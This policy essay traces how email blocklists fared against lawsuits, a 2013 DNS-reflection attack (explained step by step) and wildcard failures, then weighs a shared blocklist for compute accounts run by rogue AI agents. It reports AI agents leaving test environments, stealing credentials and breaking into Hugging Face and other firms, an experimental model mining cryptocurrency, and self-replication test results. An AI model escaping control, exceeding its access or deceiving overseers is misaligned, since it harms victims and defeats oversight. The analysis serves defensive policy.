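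Of these rulings, this one protects operators most, because it covers an operator who lists the wrong party and refuses to discuss it. But the opinion is unpublished, and California's court rules restrict its use as a precedent. O'Leary also stressed that Jared had done more than publish a list, since outsiders could use his software to test servers. An operator that supplies only data would have to argue that the data are a technical means of blocking. That argument seems plausible for a DNS blocklist, which mail servers query automatically, but much less plausible for a web page such as ROKSO that accuses named people.

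### A receiver's mistake: e360 v. Comcast

e360 also sued a receiver. It claimed that Comcast had begun to block its mail indiscriminately in 2005 and by 2007 would no longer discuss the matter. It made four claims, under the federal computer crime statute, the First Amendment, the law on interference with future business and the Illinois consumer fraud statute.

Judge Zagel ended e360's case against Comcast on 10 April 2008 on the written pleadings, before any trial. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, he applied Section 230 and held that a provider is not liable for mistakenly blocking mail if it acted in good faith. He wrote that the protection would be "nearly meaningless" if Comcast had to litigate whether each blocked message was spam. e360's compliance with the federal commercial email statute made no difference, because the statute lets providers refuse mail.

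Zagel wrote that "some, perhaps even a majority of people in this country" would call e360 a spammer. Spamhaus has claimed that he called it one himself, which slightly overstates what he wrote.

e360's remaining argument was bad faith. It said that Comcast let other companies send more bulk mail than it did, but it offered too little detail to support the claim. A sender called Smith did better against the same company. He alleged that Comcast had told him it didn't mind his emails and that he only needed a more expensive subscription. That would have been a commercial reason for blocking him, so the court refused to grant Comcast immunity at that stage, as Eric Goldman's blog reported in *Internet Access Provider & Blocklist Publishers Denied 230(c)(2) Immunity for Anti-Spam Efforts*.

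Smith had also sued Microsoft and Cisco, because Comcast had blamed a Microsoft quarantine system for blocking him the first time and Cisco's IronPort blocklist the second time. The early ruling went against those two companies as well. The next round of rulings, in March 2011, went largely against Smith, according to a later post on the same blog, *Bulk Emailers (Mostly) Lose Three 47 USC 230(c)(2) Rulings* (2011). A plausible claim of bad faith can therefore prolong a case for months, even if the sender eventually loses. This risk gives a receiver a reason to keep its decisions about abuse separate from its sales department.

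### Libel in England: Ames v. Spamhaus

English law has no protection as broad as Section 230, and a defendant in an English libel case who argues that an accusation is true has to prove it. Craig Ames and Robert McGee, two Californians who had run a bulk email business, sued Spamhaus and Linford for libel in London. Spamhaus had named them as spammers between December 2013 and May 2014, for most of that time on ROKSO and at the top of a list of the world's ten worst spammers. They also sued for misuse of private information because Spamhaus had published their addresses, and McGee claimed copyright in a photograph of himself.

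Spamhaus asked the High Court to dismiss the claims. Under English law, a libel claimant must show that publication seriously harmed his reputation or is likely to do so. Spamhaus argued that the two men had no reputation in England to harm, and that at most 176 relevant readers there had seen the detailed accusations.

On 27 January 2015 Mr Justice Warby let the case proceed. *The Spam Defamation Case* (Society for Computers and Law, 2015) sets out his reasons. He did not trust the figure of 176, partly because Spamhaus had at first given false evidence about whether it could measure its readership. More than 2,300 other people might have seen the names on the lists without opening the details. Other websites had repeated the accusation, and a publisher is responsible for repetition it could reasonably foresee. The claimants had also done business in Britain and said they planned to do more.

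Warby also reasoned that readers would probably believe the accusation, because both sides agreed that people regard Spamhaus as authoritative and reliable. Receivers adopt a blocklist because of its reputation, but that reputation also makes a false accusation by its operator more damaging and potentially more expensive.

Warby also allowed the claimants to add a claim over publication in the United States, according to 5RB's *Ames & anor v The Spamhaus Project Ltd & anor* (2015), a summary by the chambers of the claimants' barristers. He decided that they had a real prospect of proving serious harm, but not whether they had suffered it or whether they were spammers.

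The case ended in June 2015 with a settlement in which, according to Spamhaus, the claimants paid its legal fees. Word to the Wise's *ROKSO lawsuit settled* (2015) adds that people have tried to sue Spamhaus for years and "have failed every time". That overstates Spamhaus' record, since e360 won on liability, but it is closer to the truth about damages.

Ames and McGee sued over pages that named them, showed where they lived and in effect called them criminals. Withdrawing ROKSO from public view reduced the risk of such lawsuits, but Spamhaus could still be sued. DatabaseUSA served its lawsuit on Spamhaus' legal agent in London, according to The Internet Patrol.

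### The attack of March 2013

Some of the parties Spamhaus listed attacked its servers instead of suing. CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company, advertised that it would host anything except child pornography and material related to terrorism. Spamhaus listed it in March 2013. On 18 March, Spamhaus came under a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with more traffic than it can handle.

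The attackers used a technique called DNS reflection, which turned other people's servers against Spamhaus:

1. They looked for open resolvers, DNS resolvers that answer queries from anybody on the internet.
2. They sent these resolvers queries with a forged source address, which belonged to Spamhaus. Unlike a mail delivery, a DNS query normally needs only one packet, and the resolver replies to whatever address is on it.
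3. They chose queries that have long answers. If a query of 40 bytes produces an answer of 3,000 bytes, each resolver sends out 75 times as much traffic as it receives.
4. The resolvers sent all these answers to Spamhaus, which had not asked for them. It could not see where the queries had really come from.

The traffic reportedly peaked at 300 gigabits per second, three times the largest attack previously reported. With the 75-fold multiplication in the example, the attackers would have needed to send only about four gigabits per second themselves. The 300-gigabit figure became public through Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks and had good reason to publicise a record.

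The attack took Spamhaus' website offline, and Spamhaus turned to Cloudflare for help. Cloudflare spread the attack traffic across data centres around the world that share the same IP addresses, so each one received only the traffic that started nearest to it. The attackers then targeted the companies that connected Cloudflare to the rest of the internet. After more than a week, Linford said Spamhaus had withstood the attack.

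The blocklists were harder to disable than the website because large receivers kept copies on their own networks, where an attack on Spamhaus could not reach them. The attackers would have had to keep Spamhaus's servers down until those copies were too old to be useful.

Spanish police arrested Sven Olaf Kamphuis of CyberBunker on 26 April 2013. He had said publicly that CyberBunker was retaliating because Spamhaus abused its influence. He spent 55 days in custody before Spain handed him over to the Netherlands, where a court convicted him and sentenced him to 240 days, suspending the part he had not yet served. A London schoolboy who was 16 at the time of the attacks pleaded guilty to his part in them and received 240 hours of community service. These sentences were light for an attack of that size, so fear of punishment may not do much to deter attacks on blocklist operators.

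A smaller operator had fared much worse ten years earlier. In 2003 a similar attack overwhelmed the servers of Jared's Osirusoft while he was away from home and unable to fight it off. Some of the mail that depended on his system arrived late or not at all, and he gave up the lists when he returned. Receivers had been checking a large share of the world's email against data that Jared published alone and for free, with no spare servers and nobody to take over while he was travelling.

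### Why a dead list can block everyone

According to O'Leary, Jared set Osirusoft to send messages telling people to stop using it, which the opinion calls "a form of surrender". In practice, the list began returning every address as listed, so any receiver that still used it to reject mail refused messages from everyone.

A DNS blocklist can appear to list every address, although its operator hasn't entered any, if its domain has a wildcard. This is a single DNS record that answers for every name that has no record of its own.

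The operator of a closed blocklist may deliberately make it answer "listed" to every query. Mail servers can go on querying a list for years after it closes, and somebody has to pay for the servers and bandwidth to handle those queries. The operator usually doesn't know who administers the mail servers, but a "listed" answer alerts the administrators at once through complaints about missing mail. The operator of the Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) announced in 2014 that it was closing. At the start of 2015 it made the list answer "listed" to every query because so many servers were still querying it. Receivers that only added points for a match gave every message a worse spam score, while those that rejected mail on a match lost all their mail.

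Vixie had handled the old RBL domain more gently by making it return "not listed". AHBL's operator had a reasonable complaint about administrators who ignored his notice, but the wildcard also harmed innocent people who emailed those administrators' users.

In 2021 the same thing happened by accident to SpamCop, a list still in operation. Its owner, by then the network equipment company Cisco, let the registration of spamcop.net lapse at the end of January. The domain went to a parking service, which shows advertisements on unused domains and answers every query with the address of its own web server. For some hours, until Cisco renewed the domain, many receiving mail servers treated that address as a listing and rejected legitimate mail.

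The parking service's address did not begin with 127, so a receiver that accepted only the codes SpamCop had documented would have ignored it. Levine's rule that any A record counts as a listing made the accident worse. Receivers are safest when they act only on the codes that an operator publishes for listings.

SORBS, a long-running list owned by the security company Proofpoint, closed with less disruption. Proofpoint retired it in June 2024 and emptied it of data, so receivers that kept querying it got the answer "not listed". They lost whatever protection SORBS had given them, but they didn't lose mail.

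Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines, RFC 6471, had set out in 2012 how an operator should close a list. The operator must announce the closure in advance, on its website and wherever users are likely to see it, and should continue the warnings for at least a month. It must not list the entire internet. It should direct the remaining queries away from its servers so that they stop costing money, but never towards an uninvolved third party. It should also keep the domain registered indefinitely, because a later owner could otherwise list everyone, by accident or on purpose.

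Under the last of these recommendations, a volunteer who has quit would keep paying a registration fee indefinitely. Nobody can enforce any of the recommendations, and three years after the rule against listing everyone was published, AHBL broke it. Receivers can protect themselves better by regularly checking a list's test addresses, because a wildcard makes 127.0.0.1, which should never be listed, appear to be listed. Administrators who have forgotten that they use the list need this check most, so it has to be built into the mail software.

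### Which threat did the most harm

The failures of Osirusoft, AHBL and SpamCop probably blocked more innocent mail than any other event described here, though nobody has counted the lost messages. An ordinary false positive blocks one sender at many receivers, whereas a wildcard DNS record matches every address and so blocks all senders at each receiver that rejects mail on a match. Attentive administrators could fix the problem quickly, because their own users complained about missing mail and they only had to delete a line of configuration. A small firm listed on the SBL by mistake may wait much longer for a fix.

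Network attacks did less harm to bystanders but more harm to lists run by small operators. The attack on Osirusoft ended a service that a large share of email depended on. A reportedly record-breaking attack ten years later did not stop Spamhaus, largely because it had more money, spare servers and powerful allies. Such attacks therefore tend to concentrate blocklists among a few large operators.

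Lawsuits interrupted blocking less than network attacks and shutdowns did. They got some companies off MAPS' list and gave operators a reason to be careful about naming people. Defending even a weak case also cost money that small operators might not have. But plaintiffs who got a mistaken or disputed entry removed generally did so through confidential settlements, which didn't help senders who couldn't afford to sue.

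A domain lapse at Spamhaus could do more damage than SpamCop's did in 2021, because far more receivers reject mail based on Spamhaus listings. Many receivers did not use SpamCop or gave its listings only a few points in their spam scores. If spamhaus.org began to answer "listed" to every query, even for an afternoon, much of the world's email could bounce before administrators found the setting to change.

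## What a shared list of rogue-agent compute accounts could contain

Mail operators share blocklists because a spammer thrown off one network can move to another. Compute providers, the companies that rent out processors, could face a similar problem with rogue agents, which here means AI agents that run and acquire resources without the authorisation of any responsible person or organisation. If a provider discovers a rogue agent behind a customer account and closes it, an agent with money and a copy of its files elsewhere could rent from another provider the same day. The new provider would know nothing of the agent's history. With a shared list, the first provider could warn the rest.

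As of December 2026, no such list appears to exist and nobody seems to have publicly proposed one, though parts of the idea appear in other proposals.

### The nearest existing proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers be required to verify the identity of heavy users, and that regulators check the results against global watchlists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that such checks are weak when each provider runs them alone, because a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others or take it abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) finds the same problem with audits of how much computation each customer uses, and concludes that cloud providers would probably need a platform for sharing information.

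The closest precedent concerns human hackers who rent servers to disguise where their attacks come from. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (an American think tank), recommends that cloud providers form a consortium. Its members could use federated learning, which trains a shared detection model without pooling customer data.

A more recent proposal covers AI agents but would not circulate a list of accounts. On 4 August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from incidents, modelled on NASA's reporting scheme for aviation, and disclaims "blame or enforcement". Members would report cases in which an AI system gets into somebody else's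 computers without permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions, identities and credentials, and so would hold much of the information needed for a list of accounts. But members would have four business days to file their first report, and in that time an expelled agent could rent compute from a dozen other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft.

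### What agents can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers without help. Its test suite, RepliBench, breaks the process into parts: obtaining money and processors, obtaining a model's weights (the files that make up the model), copying them to a rented machine and keeping the model running there. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

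These results do not show that a model could escape and survive. The tasks are simplified, and many use imitation cloud and payment services. The UK AI Security Institute tests each part separately, so a model could pass every test and still fail to carry out the whole sequence undetected. The models did best at obtaining money and processors and worst at copying themselves and persisting. The Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no model try to replicate itself unprompted.

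The early steps matter most for a shared list because a provider can refuse a customer at that stage. When the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, it found that models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. Proper identity checks might therefore have stopped those models without a shared list. But the newest models in the trends report date from 2025, and more recent ones may do better.

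### Whose computers the Hugging Face attackers used

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents to test how well its models could attack computer systems, so they were not rogue in the full sense. But nobody had authorised them to leave the test environment or use other people's machines.

OpenAI's August technical report says the agents ran on the company's own research machines. On 8 July they found a way onto the internet, where they collected login credentials that people had carelessly left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also took over software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud compute company, and stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

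A list of accounts rented by rogue agents would have been of little use here, because the agents ran in OpenAI's research environment and the outside accounts they used belonged to real customers. Listing those accounts might have interrupted the attack, but it would have meant listing victims, as Spamhaus' XBL usually does.

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to a test of this kind but said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The account of these warnings relies on OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune's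 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack on its systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the two cases only on 20 July, after a further alert, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. The name of an OpenAI server and the storage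 account at the unnamed company also appeared in both investigations.

The companies solved the case by matching identifiers that each had found separately, which is the best argument in the episode for some kind of shared list. If Hugging Face had circulated the storage account's name immediately after finding it, the account's host could have frozen the account, and OpenAI could have searched its own records for the name. The entry would have been useful even without identifying who was responsible.

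### Identifying an account to another provider

A mail server receives the address of every machine that connects to it, but a compute account has no equivalent identifier. An account number is meaningful only to the company that issued it, and an expelled agent will get a new one from the next company anyway. Each entry would have to contain something the next provider could recognise, such as a payment card, a phone number, a company name, a cryptocurrency wallet or the addresses used to log in.

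Each of these details can point to the wrong person. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, points out that abusers obtain cloud resources as ordinary customers, with stolen cards or identities, or by hijacking real customers' accounts. Listing a stolen card's number may keep its owner from renting a server. An entry should therefore record how the agent seems to have got the account. Spamhaus similarly gives hacked domains a different return code from criminal ones.

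Resellers create a further risk of collateral blocking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes layers of resellers between cloud companies and the people who use their machines. If a provider lists a reseller's payment details, it also lists all of the reseller's customers.

Sharing these details also exposes private information about people who may be innocent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider even ordinary identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. Providers could share a hash of each detail, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, so that others could look for matches without reading the original. This works poorly for phone numbers because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a fast computer can hash all of them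 within minutes to find the match. Stronger methods reveal only the matches, but they are slower and harder to run than a DNS lookup.

A 2015 statute protects American companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but it lapsed in September 2025. By the spring of 2026, Congress had extended it only to September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. It is also unclear whether a customer's phone number would count as threat information.

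Listing the agent instead of the account would avoid some of these problems, but an agent is even harder to identify. A provider could search for a particular model's files, but an agent could evade the search by altering a file slightly, and thousands of legitimate customers may run the same freely available model. Agents also have no reliable pattern of behavior to look for. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agents' failures often leave "no signature to match".

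### Who could supply the evidence

Spamhaus can run spamtraps on its own servers because spammers send their messages to strangers, but an agent on a rented machine may send nothing to anyone. Three parties might notice it: its hosting provider, the developer of the model it uses, and any victim it attacks.

The host already records which processors a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth they use. These records show that a customer is busy, but rarely why. Inspecting the work itself raises privacy problems, and a customer who rents bare hardware can largely block the inspection. Watching for unusual patterns is of limited help because malicious accounts "may be idle for extended periods or behave in ordinary ways", according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

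The host can still be the first to notice a rogue agent. *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, a CircleID article by Justin Philip Flores, describes an experimental model at Alibaba that began using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's ordinary firewall flagged the traffic. Anthropic did not discover until late July 2026 that its models had broken into three companies during tests, the earliest in April, although the logs had been on its own servers all along. Flores concludes that AI services need a reputation system like the one for email, and discloses that he has written a draft standard for one. His examples support the narrower point that somebody has to watch the network, but both companies were observing machines they controlled, and a cloud provider can see less of what its customers do.

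A model's developer can see a great deal when an agent sends its requests to the developer's own service. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners that relies on this, because the company serving the model logs each request against an account. The method does not cover agents that run their model on machines they control, such as a rogue agent that has copied its own weights to a rented server. The list most needs to catch agents of this kind, but the developer would have little information about them.

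Victims have the clearest evidence of harm but often little evidence of who caused it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, some of them decoys, and could not identify the model.

Decoy credentials might be the closest equivalent to a spamtrap. The agents in the July attack searched for exposed passwords and access tokens and tried them. A provider could publicly expose tokens that no real customer has a reason to use, and record every attempt to use one. As with a spamtrap, the attempt itself would be evidence of misuse, so no outsider would have to inspect anybody's private work. But human thieves also collect exposed tokens, so an attempt wouldn't show that an agent was responsible.

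Other people can see an account attacking computers, but none of these kinds of evidence can show that no person is responsible for the account. The simplest way to find out is to ask the customer and see whether an identifiable person answers. Entries would be easier to defend if they recorded what an account did and whether anybody had taken responsibility for it, without claiming that an agent was in charge.

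### Why most entries could be wrong

Rogue agents are presumably very rare among compute customers, so even an accurate test could flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all providers together have 10 million accounts and that 100 of them belong to rogue agents. A detection system that catches 90% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the innocent ones would flag 90 rogue accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. A real system would probably wrongly flag a larger share of innocent accounts.

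1. The system catches 90% of 100 rogue accounts, which gives 90 correct entries.
2. It also flags 0.01% of the 9,999,900 innocent accounts, which gives about 1,000 false entries.
3. Of the 1,090 entries, 90 are correct. That is about 8%, or one in twelve.

The same test would work very well on email, where spam is common. Among 10 million messages, half of them spam, it would catch 4.5 million spam messages and wrongly flag about 500 legitimate ones. For even half of the entries on the compute list to be correct, the test could wrongly flag at most about one in 111,000 innocent accounts.

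If every flagged account goes through a second check that confirms 90% of the correct entries and only 1% of the false ones, the list keeps 81 correct entries and 10 false ones, so 89% of its entries are correct. But it then misses 19 of the 100 rogue accounts instead of 10.

| Method | Rogue accounts listed | Innocent accounts listed | Share of entries that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
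| Two independent checks | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| Second check confirms half of the first one's mistakes | 81 | about 500 | 14% |

The improvement depends on the checks being independent, meaning that an innocent account flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent account to fail the second. Suppose the first system flags new customers who pay in cryptocurrency and run many processors overnight. If the second also looks at payment and working hours, it will confirm many of the first system's mistakes. The last row of the table shows the result if it confirms half of them. The checks also aren't independent if a second provider closes an account because the first one listed it, and the list then counts the closure as confirmation. The three-provider rule for Spamhaus' register of spam operations may have had the same weakness.

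A report from a victim and an observation by the host would be a better pair, because they come from different sources and concern different facts. Having a person contact the customer and read the evidence would also be a good second check. Spamhaus makes far too many automated detections to review this way, but a list of 1,090 cases is manageable. At two hours each, the work would take 2,180 hours, somewhat more than a year for one employee. The work would grow if providers tested all accounts repeatedly. Twelve monthly rounds could produce up to 12,000 false entries a year if the mistakes fell on different customers each time.

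The result also depends on how many rogue agents there are, which nobody knows. With ten instead of 100, the two independent checks would leave about eight correct entries and ten false ones. If there are none now, every entry would be false. Providers would therefore be unwise to build an automatic list before confirming some real cases by hand.

### Responses short of suspension, and when an entry should expire

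Suspending a compute account requires stronger evidence than delaying an email, because it can do more harm. A sender whose message bounces learns of the problem and can send it again, but a customer whose account is suspended may lose days of computation. If the account runs a hospital's booking system or a shop's website, the suspension also affects other people immediately.

Waiting for strong evidence is also risky. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe have an abuse problem* argues that abuse reports and blocklist updates take hours, which is too slow to stop agents that can set up infrastructure and then abandon it. This slightly underrates blocklists, since Spamhaus' updates take only minutes. Distributing a shared list need not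 be slow, but human review will cause delay. Providers could respond quickly with easily reversible steps and keep irreversible ones for cases with stronger evidence.

| What the provider knows | What it could do | What an innocent customer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A new applicant's details match an entry | Ask for proof of identity before renting anything | Some time and privacy |
| One source reports harmful activity from a running account | Contact the customer, stop new rentals and restrict outgoing connections | Some capacity; services that need the network may fail |
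| Two independent sources agree and no identifiable person has answered | Freeze the machines and save their memory and disks | Service until somebody answers |
| Investigators confirm the case, or nobody comes forward by a published deadline | Close the account and keep the evidence | Everything, unless an appeal succeeds in time |

Freezing a machine preserves the agent's files for investigators, whereas deleting it would destroy them. Freezing is harder when a job runs on hundreds of processors, though customers with large jobs usually save their progress at intervals. The list could recommend a response with each entry, but providers might ignore the recommendation, just as many mail servers treat all of a blocklist's return codes the same.

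Most identifiers on the list should expire quickly. Abusers rapidly open, use and abandon cloud accounts, and banks replace stolen cards. An old entry is then more likely to flag the owner of a stolen card or the next person to hold a phone number than the rogue agent.

Short expiry is safer for email than it would be for compute accounts. A CSS entry can lapse quickly because Spamhaus' sensors will detect the address again if the spam resumes. No comparable sensors monitor rented processors, so an agent could wait for its entry to expire. One compromise would be to weaken entries in stages. After a week, a match would no longer justify freezing an account, but for some months a provider could still ask a new applicant who matched the entry for identification.

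### An appeal that the agent writes itself

People listed by mistake need a way to appeal, but a rogue agent could use it too. Spamhaus asks what a customer has done to fix the problem, and an agent could answer convincingly because a language model can easily write many polite, detailed explanations. The list's operators would have to decide appeals on evidence that is harder to fake than a written explanation.

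Existing rules give little guidance about whom to ask. Identity checks in finance assume that a human holds the account, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests checking which legal person stands behind an agent, what the agent has permission to do, and who can dispute or revoke its actions. The first check matters most for an appeal. A provider could accept the form from anyone but restore the account only after an identifiable person has shown control of the original payment method and accepted responsibility for what the account does.

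The rule should not treat an appeal written by an agent as proof of guilt. Companies may let agents manage their cloud accounts, and such an agent might file the appeal because it was the first to notice the suspension. But without a record of the agent's authority, the provider cannot tell whether the appeal came from the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues more generally that any organisation dealing with an unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, how far the agent's authority extends, or whether this is the same agent the customer set up.

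An agent could still use a stolen identity or pay somebody to vouch for it. If it paid somebody, investigators would at least have a person to question. Requiring identification would also shut out some honest customers, such as a dissident who rents servers under a false name. Providers could let a trusted intermediary confirm that the customer exists without revealing the name.

The list's operator would also need staff to decide appeals, who can obtain the evidence from the provider that made the entry and overrule that provider. If provider B refuses a customer because of provider A's entry, only A has the evidence, and A has already decided against the customer. The customer may not know that A made the entry.

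The number of appeals would be a poor guide to the number of mistakes. *Cyber landlords in the AI era*, a blog post hostile to AI companies, quotes Anthropic's transparency report as counting 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 restored accounts in the second half of 2025. If the post quotes it correctly, users appealed about one in 28 bans, and 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. Nearly all the bans could have been right, or few innocent users could have thought an appeal worth the trouble. To find out, an operator would have to review a random sample of entries, including uncontested ones.

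### Reports planted against rivals

The HADES Attack paper demonstrated that outsiders can get innocent mail servers onto blocklists. They would have more to gain from manipulating a compute list. A company whose rival is about to launch a product could benefit greatly from having the rival's servers frozen for a week, and a false report might be cheaper than any other form of sabotage.

Someone could get a rival listed without filing a false report, by using a stolen password to run an attack from the rival's account and letting the victim report it truthfully. The victim and the host would each have real, independently obtained evidence pointing to the wrong party. In July the agents put Modal's customer and the owner of the storage account in this position without intending to harm either. A rogue agent could also file false reports itself, to overwhelm the reviewers or to get the people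 investigating it listed.

The base-rate calculation assumes that mistakes are accidental, so it does not cover planted evidence. If 50 planted cases pass both checks, the list will have 81 correct entries and 60 false ones, and the correct share will fall from 89% to 57%. A third check of the same kind might not help, since whoever planted the evidence can prepare for that too.

Only a report from a named member should create an entry. Members would have to keep the underlying evidence and would lose the right to report after repeated false accusations, which would discourage careless and malicious reporting. Reports from outsiders could still start an inquiry. The best protection against evidence planted through a hijacked account is to contact the customer before freezing anything that can safely wait. A real company will usually answer within hours and can show that somebody else logged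 in. It should then get its account back with a new password, and the entry should keep only the intruder's details.

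## Whether compute providers would follow such a list, and what it would achieve

Even an accurate list of rogue-agent accounts would do nothing unless compute providers checked it and turned away customers who matched. Mail operators adopted blocklists without any government telling them to, mainly because the lists immediately made their own work easier, a motive that is much weaker for compute providers.

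### What a provider gains by refusing a customer

A compute provider that refuses a rogue agent loses a customer, whereas a mail server loses nothing by refusing spam, because spammers don't pay it. If the agent pays its bills and attacks somebody else, the provider keeps the money while other people suffer the harm.

The provider does have its own reason to refuse an account that won't pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new account would spend $10,000 a month, of which $3,000 is profit. If the payment card is stolen and the bank takes the money back, the provider loses the $7,000 it spent running the machines. At a 30% chance of a stolen card, the expected profit is zero (0.7 × $3,000 − 0.3 × $7,000), and above that the provider should refuse. Providers would therefore be willing to use a list of stolen cards. But they don't have this financial reason to refuse an agent that pays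 with money it has earned.

Fraud involving AI has become expensive, but much of the cost falls on customers. Criminals steal the credentials of a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's investigators saw bills of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. Providers lose money more directly when somebody exploits free credits. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that advertised that it pooled accounts with bonuses such as Amazon's $100 credit and sold access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15% of the official price. Amazon would benefit immediately from recognising the people behind those accounts.

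Concern for their reputation could make providers more willing to follow such a list, or less. At least 14 hosting platforms for AI applications reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which cites the security firm Wiz. One of them, Zeabur, is closing as a result, so a provider has much to lose from a public failure. But a provider that looks for abuse may find something embarrassing. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report by a committee of company representatives that advises the American president, says this risk discourages some companies from looking, particularly smaller ones.

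Legal liability could change a provider's decision most. Suppose a provider hosting a rogue agent has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 million in damages, or $10,000 on average. If 89% of the list's entries are correct, as in the earlier example with two independent checks, accepting a listed customer costs an expected $8,900, more than the $3,000 profit. If only 8% are correct, the expected cost is $800, and a provider would sensibly ignore the list. The list's accuracy therefore affects whether providers use it, as well as how fair it is. Without liability, a provider that cares only about profit has no reason to refuse a paying agent, even if the list is perfect.

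Export controls provide some evidence that legal risk can make suppliers refuse customers. Nvidia has warned customers that a bill before Congress could expose both it and them to legal action if Chinese firms use its chips through overseas data centres. It has also indicated that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Nvidia was willing to turn business away before the bill had passed the Senate, although the Commerce Department issued its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. However, a firm's nationality is much easier to establish than a rogue agent's presence, and there is no comparable rule about rogue agents.

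### Convenience, mistakes and leaving

Providers could easily add a shared list to the checks they already run on applicants. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, they compare an applicant's IP address, location, email domain and payment details, and some ask for more proof when these don't match. But any extra step can put off honest customers, and the institute describes a "natural tension" between vetting people and letting them start quickly. If only one provider demands identification, it may lose those customers to its rivals.

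Few providers can see enough to manage without outside warnings. A member of the institute's working group said that attackers were spreading their activity across several clouds, which made them harder to catch. Small providers also often lack the tools that large ones have built. In these respects they resemble mail administrators who can't compile their own blocklists. However, Spamhaus gathers much of its own evidence, whereas a compute list would depend on its users' reports. Each provider would prefer to read the others' reports without spending staff time and legal fees on filing its own.

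Mail receivers rarely notice when they block legitimate mail, and compute providers would rarely notice when they wrongly refused an applicant, who would just go elsewhere. But an existing customer whose machines stop will complain immediately and may sue, and NSTAC found that infrastructure companies have limited legal protection when they act on a false positive. Providers would therefore probably screen new applicants against a list long before they used it to suspend anyone. Screening alone would still serve the list's main purpose, which is to catch expelled agents looking for a new host.

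A compute provider could stop using the list as easily as a mail operator can drop a blocklist, and would have less reason to keep it. A mail operator who drops a good blocklist gets more spam the same day, but the only effect a compute provider notices may be higher revenue.

### How providers share warnings now

The US government has encouraged cloud providers to share information with each other since January 2021, when a White House order called for more voluntary sharing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory identity checks on foreign customers, with a possible exemption for providers that deterred abuse in other ways. Joining a data-sharing consortium would have counted in a provider's favour. A version of the AGORA policy database's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still listed the rule as a proposal.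 A year later the Atlantic Council described industry efforts as fragmented and voluntary.

Some sharing takes place in trust groups, small circles of security staff who know one another and exchange findings privately. They can act quickly and ignore the rivalry between their employers. But members stop trusting a group when it grows too large, and some take part in their own time, without their employer's support. A member can warn a colleague at another cloud provider about one account, but the group could hardly maintain a list for hundreds of providers.

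Privacy law discourages anything more formal. European rules may apply even to an IP address, and fines can reach 4% of a company's annual revenue, so a provider with European customers could risk a large fine by sending a warning that mainly helps a competitor. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. As described there, the bill does not cover warnings between providers.

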